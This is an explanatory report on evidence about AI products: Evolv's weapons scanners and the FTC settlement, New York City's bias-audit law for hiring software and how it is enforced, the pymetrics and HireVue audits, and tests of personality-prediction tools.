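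According to the FTC, school officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The agency didn't specify in its press release whether this was the share of harmless students who set off the alarm or the share of alarms that were false. In the first case, guards would have had to check about half of all students. In the second, the scanners would have performed far better than they later did in the New York subway. The first reading seems more likely, since Ferguson calls the figure a "false positive rate".

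The district replaced the high school's scanners with metal detectors and kept Evolv's in its other 12 schools, which it said it couldn't afford to re-equip. Its superintendent, Brian Nolan, told the BBC that staff at those 12 schools had since found three more knives, all because someone reported them. Nolan also told Education Week (2023) that a police officer had carried a service gun through a scanner without triggering an alarm, but that account was second-hand.

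Incidents like these can disprove a promise to detect all weapons, but they aren't enough to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many knives went through the scanners in total. Evolv says that Express has "detected and stopped" more than 355,000 weapons since 2022, according to the consumer group Truth in Advertising, but that figure doesn't show how many weapons it missed. In Rockford, Illinois, the school district's data show that the scanners found five knives and repeatedly flagged laptops.

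After the stabbing, Evolv changed "Weapons-Free Zones" on its homepage to "Safe Zones" and then to "Safer Zones". The company said on its website that it regretted any past statements that had "appeared to generalize our capabilities", and added that no technology is foolproof.

### The New York hospital and subway trials

New York City tried the scanners at a Bronx hospital in 2022 and in the subway in the summer of 2024. TechYes' *Evolv technologies ai gun scanners nyc subway* repeats figures that the news site Hell Gate obtained through a records request, covering seven months of use at the hospital. In the subway, police ran the scanners at 20 stations for 30 days. Mayor Eric Adams called the subway trial "very impressive" that August, but the police didn't release the results until October, in a four-sentence statement.

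ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gives the subway totals as 2,749 scans and 118 false positives. The scanners also found 12 knives and no guns. Assuming that each knife set off one alarm, the two trials compare as follows:

| | Bronx hospital, 2022 | Subway, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 194,000 | 2,749 |
| Alarms | 50,000 | 130 |
| False alarms | about 42,500 | 118 |
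| False alarms as a share of scans | 22% | 4.3% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 15% | 9% |

The subway's 4.3% false alarm rate is 118 false alarms divided by 2,749 scans. Strictly, the rate should exclude the 12 people carrying knives, but removing them barely changes it. Of the 130 alarms, 12 were correct, a positive predictive value of about 9%. Even that may be too high. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Weapons Scanners in NYC Subway Found Zero Guns in Month Test* (2024), police wouldn't say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that passengers may carry, such as pocket knives.

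At the hospital, most of the correct alarms came from police officers carrying their guns. Only 295 came from civilians with weapons, about one in 170 of all alarms.

At a station entrance with 10,000 passengers a day, a false alarm rate of 4.3% would mean about 430 unnecessary checks. The trial averaged only about 91 scans a day across all the stations, according to ArcaMax. It also had no metal detectors for comparison, so it couldn't test Evolv's claim that its scanners raise fewer false alarms than metal detectors do.

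The failure to find guns is weak evidence against the scanner, though it made headlines. If nobody in the sample had a gun, even a perfect scanner would have found none. Even if Express caught every gun, finding none in 2,749 scans would be consistent with up to about one passenger in 900 carrying one. People with guns may also have avoided the scanners, since passengers could refuse a search and police didn't say how many did.

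The published figures cover only the alarms, so they can't show how many weapons the scanners missed. If Express caught 58% of knives, as it did in the Columbus test, then the 12 it found came from about 21 passengers carrying knives, and 9 got through. If it caught only a quarter, 36 got through. To find out, police would have had to search a sample of the passengers who set off no alarm, or send testers through with hidden weapons, as NCS4 did.

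The Legal Aid Society called the subway trial a "failed pilot", City & State (2024) reported. Evolv didn't respond to reporters' questions about the results, but Gizmodo reported that its chief executive had said earlier that subways weren't a good use for the product. The trial is therefore better evidence about the city's plan than about how Express performs in a school.

### The FTC's complaint and settlement

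The FTC sued Evolv in federal court on November 26, 2024, and settled the same day. In the first of two counts, it alleged that Evolv's claims about the scanner's effectiveness were false and unsubstantiated. As Ferguson summarises the complaint, Express didn't reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings, and at higher settings the false positive rate rose to as much as 50%. The FTC also cited Evolv's advice to schools about a more sensitive setting it introduced in 2023 to catch more knives. Evolv warned that the setting would still miss some knives, would raise more false alarms and might need extra staff. It also suggested using conveyor belts for harmless items, which would make an Evolv checkpoint much more like the metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

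In the second count, the FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised the NCS4 test as independent without disclosing that Evolv helped design it, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored luncheons at NCS4 conferences. A company can therefore face a deception charge over how it describes a test, separately from any charge over the product.

The order the FTC filed with its *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Evolv from making claims about weapons detection, false alarms, labour costs or test results unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them. EFF described this as a ban on making such claims at all, which leaves out the exception for claims Evolv can support. The order doesn't require an outside test or the publication of any evidence.

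Some schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them. The order excluded schools that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days and schools that had bought 15 or more. Utica's board approved its purchase in March 2022, so the district may have signed slightly too early to qualify.

Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Evolv (2024) said that the inquiry was about "past marketing language", and that it was pleased the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology" or obtain any money. But the allegation that Express doesn't reliably detect guns and knives at average settings clearly challenges its effectiveness, even though the case concerned advertising and Evolv could go on selling the scanner. The lack of a payment doesn't vindicate Evolv either, because, as Ferguson explains, the FTC sued under a provision that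 has allowed only orders about future conduct since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling. Ferguson thought that even the right to cancel was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority.

### Lawsuits and sales since the settlement

Investors had also sued, alleging that Evolv misled them about its product, testing, contracts and accounting. The company has admitted booking some revenue early or incorrectly between 2022 and 2024. It agreed to pay $15 million to settle, about 9% of the estimated maximum damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). A judge gave preliminary approval in April 2026 and set a final hearing for that September.

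A second group of shareholders sued on Evolv's behalf. To settle the case, Evolv agreed that its board would discuss compliance with the FTC order at least once a year, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026). A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in August 2026 without ruling on the allegations, which Evolv denies.

Evolv added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). In June the Department of Homeland Security added Evolv's new bag scanner to its list of designated anti-terrorism technologies, which already included Express. The designation limits a seller's legal liability and isn't a published measurement of how many weapons a scanner catches.

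Evolv may have improved Express since 2021, but nobody appears to have published a new detection test in 2025 or 2026. The best public figure for how often it misses large knives still comes from the 24 walkthroughs in Columbus.

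## New York City's required bias audits of hiring software

Evolv chose whether to have its scanner tested and helped decide what the public learned about the result. Employers in New York City have less choice about some of their hiring software. Local Law 144 requires employers that use this software to hire an independent auditor every year to check it for race and sex bias, and to post a summary of the audit online. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

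By late 2024, employers and vendors had published more than a hundred of these audits, nearly all based on the same statistic. Few other AI products have this much published audit data, but readers can learn little from it about whether the software is fair.

### Which tools the law covers and what employers must do

Local Law 144 dates from December 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to CIO Dive, a trade publication, the agency proposed rules, revised them after a public hearing and held a second hearing before finalizing them. It began enforcement in July 2023.

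The law covers "automated employment decision tools". These are tools built with machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains how DCWP's rules narrow that phrase. A tool counts only if the employer does one of three things:

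- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other factor
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a manager's judgment.

An employer that gives a résumé score and an interview equal weight would therefore seem to fall outside the law, but the same software would be covered if the score counted slightly more than the interview. The law also applies only to people who have applied for a specific position, as the law firm Fisher Phillips points out, so it doesn't cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply.

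The law applies to employers and employment agencies, although most lease the software from a vendor. Wright and colleagues explain that a city can regulate employers in its territory but not software companies based elsewhere. A vendor may supply an audit of its product, but the employer remains responsible for compliance. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company or in the outcome. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a stake, since the law requires employers to hire the auditor.

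An employer has to publish only a summary of the audit. The summary must include the results for each race and sex group and the number of applicants the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. The employer must also tell candidates that it will use the tool. DLA Piper says this notice informs people of a right to opt out by requesting another selection process, but according to Wright and colleagues, the employer doesn't have to offer an alternative unless some other law requires one, for example for a disabled applicant. On their reading, the only sure way to avoid the software is not to apply.

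According to Wright and colleagues, penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, with a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days). The real ceiling is unclear because the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. Job seekers can't sue under the law.

### How the audits measure bias

Some tools decide who moves forward in the hiring process. For these, the auditor works out the share of each group that advances, which is the group's selection rate, and then compares the groups:

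impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The auditor makes the same comparison by race or ethnicity, and again for combinations such as Black women and Asian men.

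The women's ratio in this example is exactly 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Under that rule, US agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring method puts one group at a disadvantage. If one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The ratio alone can't prove illegal discrimination or rule it out.

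Local Law 144 doesn't adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the software and still comply, although it might face a case under other discrimination laws. Raji and colleagues define an audit as a comparison with stated expectations or claims. These audits are incomplete by that definition, because the law requires a measurement but leaves readers to decide what result to expect. Wright and colleagues think the law is meant to work through publicity. Job seekers can avoid employers with bad results, which should push employers and vendors towards fairer software.

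Other tools score each applicant and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample, and uses that share in place of the selection rate. Few employers are likely to interview everyone in the top half, so the published ratio can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 14 of them are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, and the women's ratio is 0.43.

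### What 116 published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced over half of the reports. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the figures.

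Finding the audits took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers put them in privacy policies or individual job descriptions. Others posted the 2024 audit at the same web address as the 2023 one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the team could check its data.

Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Each audit can contain up to 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven race and ethnicity categories, and the 14 combinations of the two. In an earlier collection by Wright and colleagues, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 18 ratios would have about an even chance of containing at least one such ratio.

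Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance, particularly in small groups. In a group of 25 applicants who each have the same 50% chance of advancing as everyone else, fewer than 10 will advance about 11% of the time. If the top group's rate is 50%, the ratio then falls below 0.8 even though the tool treated everyone alike. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but a group of 25 in a pool of 1,000 makes up 2.5%, so this exception doesn't cover it.

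All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths that of a White group, and the rest showed no clear pattern. The published figures therefore support a vendor's claim to meet the four-fifths rule more strongly for sex than for race. The strength of that support depends on the underlying data, which was poor in many audits.

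Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, or records of real applicants. The law lets auditors pool these records from several employers, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose a large employer's software advances 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. A small employer uses the same software with a different cut-off and advances 50 of 100 men but only 25 of 100 women, so its ratio for women is 0.5. In the pooled data, 550 of 1,100 men and 525 of 1,100 women advance, and the ratio is 0.95. The small employer could post that figure on its website. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data, if any, its audit included.

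Pooling may also explain why different employers posted identical results. The team thought it likely that reports on HireVue's assessment tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington included results from the same analyses. DCI had conducted all the audits with such duplicates. The law allows employers to share an analysis, so duplicates aren't evidence of wrongdoing, but readers may mistake one reassuring analysis of a product for several independent ones.

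Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law permits when there aren't enough real records. (The team couldn't identify the type of data in the remaining 9%.) At least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so all large groups will get ratios close to 1 whatever the real tool does. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. A buyer can't learn anything about a tool's effect on real applicants from results like these.

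Under the law's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, because the most selected group's rate is the denominator. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In 86% of the audits, the team couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose.

Auditors and vendors still drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group, so readers can't test the claim. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

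### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Applicants usually don't have to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Several lacked it for well over half. Auditors leave applicants with missing information out of the impact ratios, although the software assessed them like everyone else.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter. They supposed that all the unknown applicants might belong to one group, and then calculated the group's selection rate if none of them had advanced and if all of them had:

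lowest possible rate = known members who advanced ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

highest possible rate = (known members who advanced + unknown applicants) ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

Suppose 40 of a group's 100 known members advanced, the group membership of another 50 applicants is unknown, and the most selected group has a selection rate of 0.5. The published impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If the 50 unknown applicants all belonged to the group and none advanced, its rate would be 40 ÷ 150 = 0.27 and its ratio 0.53. If they all advanced, its rate would be 90 ÷ 150 = 0.6 and its ratio 1.2, which exceeds 1 because the method still divides by the other group's rate of 0.5, even though that group would no longer be the most selected. The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, so the group might be at a serious disadvantage or might be selected more often than any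 other.

Using this method, the team found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The team acknowledged that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group, so it also tried the milder assumption that they divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants. Under that assumption, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

If the group in the example makes up a fifth of the known applicants, then under the milder assumption 10 of the 50 unknown applicants belong to it, and the possible range narrows to 0.73–0.91. Auditors could also narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants advanced. The team recommends this, but the law doesn't require it. The last row of the table is for the case where 20 of the 50 advanced.

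| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All belong to the group, and all or none advanced | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| 10 belong to the group, and all or none of those advanced | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Any number may belong to the group, and 20 of the 50 advanced | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The 70% and 28% figures count ratios that could be below 0.8, including those that were below it as published, so they are not rates of discrimination. The milder assumption could also be wrong, for example if people who expect discrimination are less willing to state their race. The calculation tells us little about very small groups, because many audits had so few Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants that even a little missing data would allow almost any ratio.

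Most of the published ratios are above 0.8, but many aren't enough to confirm that the software meets the four-fifths rule. An auditor could confirm this for a particular employer if they knew the race and sex of nearly all applicants and used the employer's own data and cut-off.

### Why most employers posted nothing

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13, about 3%.

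The researchers couldn't establish that any of the employers for which the students found no posting had broken the law. Such an employer may not have been using this kind of software, or may have decided that its software fell outside the legal definition. It may have sent its notices by email, which the law allows, or put its audit on a page that the students didn't find. Less innocently, it may never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and then withheld the results to avoid trouble. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

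Whether the law covers a hiring tool depends on how much weight managers give its output, which only the employer knows. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge that decision.

Gerchick and colleagues had a similar result for the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They found audits for about 2% of these companies, while an industry report found that over 98% use software to track job applications. The gap between those figures overstates the problem, since not all such software scores or ranks people and not every large company hires in New York. But surveys suggest that employers use AI widely in recruitment, so it would be surprising if only one in twenty used a tool that the law covers.

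Employers also have a financial reason not to publish bad audit results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish one. Wright and colleagues note that such cases can cost much more than the maximum fine under Local Law 144. An employer with a bad result might therefore withhold it, stop using the tool or give the score less weight so that the law no longer applies.

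This makes the published audits a poor sample of all hiring software. Tools with good results are more likely to appear in the sample, which may partly explain why 96% of the ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. Nobody outside the companies can tell how large this effect is.

### The State Comptroller's review of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

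DCWP found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but when the Comptroller's staff examined the same audits, they found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results.

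The 17 are potential violations that no company has had to answer in a hearing, and several could belong to one company, so it doesn't follow that half of the 32 companies broke the law. Still, the gap between one and 17 is too wide to be explained by a few borderline judgments. DCWP's staff had not used the agency's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. The 32 companies came from published Cornell University and ACLU lists of employers that had posted audits online. All of them had at least tried to comply, so the comparison can't be extended to employers that posted no audit.

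DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and in June 2025 its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that it had not received a significant number. Mayuga also said that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues", had received no new resources for the law and was taking an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

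The lack of complaints may be partly due to the difficulty of reaching DCWP. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Rejected applicants may also not have known that the employer used an algorithm.

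Sources disagree about whether the law let DCWP investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues believed it did not. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely attempted it. The Comptroller had interviewed the agency's staff and read its procedures.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first point is weak because an agency that rarely looks for violations, and whose complaint line sends most callers elsewhere, would see little evidence of violations even if they were common. The second is more persuasive, given what the commissioner had told the council about resources.

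DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to direct complaints to the right staff, consult technical experts, check that employers renew their audits every year and ask for demonstrations of the software where appropriate. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The promised changes should improve how DCWP handles the cases that reach it, but most employers that post nothing will still go undetected.

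### What auditors, employers and researchers want

Auditors have criticised the law too. In an interview study by Groves and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise, auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed. The likely reason, according to Wright and colleagues, is that the employer hires the auditor but the vendor usually holds the training data and the code. The auditors also worried that the law is so open to interpretation that a dishonest company could choose the most flattering data, or comply on paper while defeating the law's purpose.

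Timko and Schmidt offer another view from within the auditing industry. They work for DCI, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, so they have a stake both in demand for audits and in how people judge them. They expect stronger enforcement to clarify what employers must do, and they report the Comptroller's criticisms of audit quality without disputing them.

Employers and their trade groups influenced the law most while the city was writing the rules. Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool and contributed to the law's omission of age, disability and pregnancy. An audit can therefore show perfect ratios for software that rejects most applicants over 50.

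Since the Comptroller's review, law firms have been advising employers to prepare for closer scrutiny. DLA Piper tells them not to assume that a vendor's audit complies with the law, and suggests a "privileged review" of their existing audits, which lawyers conduct so that the employer can keep it confidential. This advice is sensible for employers and may lead to better audits, but the public won't necessarily learn what was wrong with the old ones.

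Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep every audit on a public website. That would prevent companies from overwriting old results. It would not fully solve the problem of null compliance, because an employer could still decide that its tool falls outside the law. The researchers also want auditors to report disparities at every score level, not only at the median, to explain where their data came from, and to follow published guidelines if they declare that a tool has passed. They concede that many of these changes would be hard to make, partly because policymakers may have to agree on questions that are still open in algorithm auditing.

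### City enforcement in 2026

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, appointed a more combative DCWP commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau during the Biden administration. By April, the law firm Gibson Dunn was telling companies to reassess how they comply with the city's consumer and worker protection rules (*New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*, 2026).

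In its early action for job seekers, DCWP sent letters in February warning employment agencies against illegal fees and misleading paperwork. The letters were part of a wider campaign against hidden charges and were not about hiring software.

*NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill from that May, would create an office of AI oversight inside DCWP, with an online portal for complaints. The office would give the agency some of the expertise that Mayuga said it lacked. The bill covers AI that violates the consumer protection laws the commissioner can enforce, but it's unclear whether a complaint under Local Law 144 would qualify. The council has referred the bill to a committee.

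Levine has said that the city should regulate AI partly by enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, a report on an October city council hearing. The agency now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. In November it advised companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools, pricing algorithms and customer service chatbots. No fine or lawsuit under Local Law 144 appears to have become public in 2026.

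## Hiring software tested outside the New York law

The New York law lets auditors pool applicants from several employers. In 2026, researchers examined one vendor's records job by job and found racial gaps that did not show in its pooled figures. An earlier audit of the vendor's source code had missed these gaps, mainly because it wasn't designed to look at real applicants.

### The 2026 study of pymetrics

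The vendor was pymetrics, whose customers had job applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as trust, planning and appetite for risk. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its own database, based only on how they played. The model then marked each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend", and employers typically rejected those it did not recommend.

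*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The data came from pymetrics, which could remove confidential information before publication but couldn't veto the findings.

When the researchers pooled all the applications, every racial group they studied passed the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics' own researchers had reported earlier. They then compared the groups within each position, and counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of positions tested.

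| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 | 25.9% |

The totals differ because the researchers tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had stated their race. In the 82 positions where the software had an adverse impact on Black applicants, its recommendation rate for them was on average 29 percentage points below the rate for the most recommended group. In the pooled data, the rate for Black applicants was less than 6 points below the rate for White applicants.

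Pooling can hide gaps like these if they run in opposite directions. In this invented example, 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 65 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.77 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 105 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.95 |

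The software fails the four-fifths rule for each job but passes comfortably when an auditor combines them. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave a similar example with warehouse and finance jobs in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), and called it "roughly the pattern we found". The table of actual results suggests a less symmetrical pattern, since only 4 positions had adverse impact on White applicants. Most of the averaging out probably came from the many positions where the gaps were small or slightly favoured Black applicants.

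Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether the software repeatedly rejected the same people. Of the applicants who tried for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each application had independently faced the average 42% chance of rejection, the figure would have been about 3%. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so similar models scored the same data. The researchers found no such pattern in an earlier experiment in which other economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies.

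Dunham writes that the software "discriminated" against Black and Asian applicants, which goes further than the evidence. An employer may have a lawful defence for adverse impact if its selection method predicts job performance. The researchers had no data on whether the software did so, or on whom the employers hired. About 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race. Only 16% gave the United States as their country and over half gave none, so US employment law may not have covered many of the applications.

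The cause of the gaps is also unknown. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Bana guessed that some of the behaviour the games record acts as a proxy for race, but said the team had no causal evidence.

### The audit of pymetrics' source code

In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) wrote that "we proactively debias each of our algorithms" to comply with federal rules. Academics at Northeastern University had examined that promise in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe what they checked:

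- The code tested each model against the four-fifths rule before release, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups.
- The models didn't use race or sex as inputs.
- The auditors fed the system manipulated training data and couldn't get a biased model past the tests.
- pymetrics' method of filling in missing game data made little difference to the fairness results.

The auditors found that a careless or dishonest employee could upload a model without testing it, because the software didn't enforce the check. pymetrics relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits of the audit.

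Those limits are important given the 2026 study. The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to examine combinations of race and sex. They didn't investigate whether the games measure anything useful for a job. They also left out pymetrics' annual "back-testing", in which the company says it re-tests each model on actual applicants and replaces any model that fails.

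Before release, pymetrics tested its models on typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group. Real applicants for a particular job may play differently. Wilson and colleagues raised this problem and considered back-testing a sensible safeguard, but had no evidence of how well it worked.

The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Pymetrics did test its standard models as it had promised, at least in 2020, but passing didn't guarantee that a model would meet the four-fifths rule with real applicants. (Some of the 82 positions may have used models that later failed back-testing.) *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the audit as an example of accountable AI "done well". That is still a fair description of how the auditors worked, but their result isn't evidence of fair outcomes.

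pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, which received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problems. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, has posted the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the auditors wrote the final report alone and say the company's staff didn't alter the methods or results.

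pymetrics changed hands in August 2022, and Harver now sells its games as the Soft Skills Platform. BABL AI audited the platform for the New York law in July 2025, using Harver's tests on applicants from 2024. In those pooled results, the software recommended Black applicants most often, at 59.0%, compared with 57.1% of White and 53.9% of Asian applicants. Either the models or the mix of applicants must have changed since the years that Bommasani and colleagues studied. The pooled rates can't show whether individual positions still have large gaps.

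BABL AI gave the platform a "pass" on its own criteria but said that the audit "did not certify that the model is 'bias-free'". Yet pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, the plain-language summary published with the audit, tells applicants that the findings ensure "our tools are fair and unbiased".

### How HireVue described its audit

HireVue, which sells software for scoring recorded interviews and games, overstated an audit in a similar way in 2021. It had hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. According to HR Brew (2022), ORCAA reviewed documents, tried the product and interviewed people with a stake in it, including advocates for minority and neurodivergent candidates. Unlike Wilson's team at pymetrics, it didn't audit the code.

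ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2021) covers only HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. ORCAA concluded that these "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but warned that its review was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms" and did not examine assessments built for individual clients. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case, and it warned that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.

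In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable conclusion and said the audit concerned early-career hiring. But it called this "a representative use case", which the auditor had specifically declined to do, and it didn't mention the other limits. The Markup (2021) reported that several news outlets had accused the company of mischaracterising the audit. HireVue replied that it had been transparent because it had made the report public. This is partly a fair defence, since anyone who followed the link could see the discrepancy.

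Outsiders can check little of the report, because it contains no selection rates for any group and ORCAA accepted HireVue's word on which problems it had fixed. One problem involved the roughly 5% of videos that the software sent to a human reviewer because they contained too little to score. Minority candidates gave very short answers more often, so the software sent a larger share of their videos to review. HireVue closed that gap by having the algorithm score short answers, but this doesn't show that the scores are fair. The audit supports HireVue's fairness claim for only one kind of assessment, and that support rests on a review of the company's own evidence.

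HireVue also commissioned industrial psychologists, Landers Workforce Science (2021), to assess whether its tests were valid. The product has changed considerably since both reviews. HireVue stopped using candidates' facial movements in new assessments in early 2020 and was removing them from older ones at their annual reviews. Fortune (2021) reported that only about 20% of HireVue's customers used the automated scoring at the time. In January 2023, HireVue began a new round of bias audits under New York's proposed rules, covering several job levels and uses.

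### Personality scores that depended on the file format

A hiring tool can treat every group alike and still measure nothing meaningful. An outsider can test for one sign of this by having the tool score the same person twice, without knowing which applicants are good. If the two scores differ widely, at least one must be wrong.

In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that estimate a job seeker's personality from a CV or a LinkedIn profile. Both vendors treated the two sources as interchangeable. When the researchers submitted real job seekers' documents, the products produced substantially different personality profiles depending on the source. Crystal also frequently gave different scores to PDF and plain-text versions of the same CV.

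Psychologists usually measure this kind of consistency with a correlation, where 1 means two sets of scores line up perfectly. A common threshold is 0.80, but a standard textbook that Rhea and colleagues cite gives 0.90 as the "bare minimum" for decisions about individuals and recommends 0.95. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, as on many IQ tests, one person's two scores typically differ by 9 or 10 points at a correlation of 0.80 and by about 5 at 0.95.

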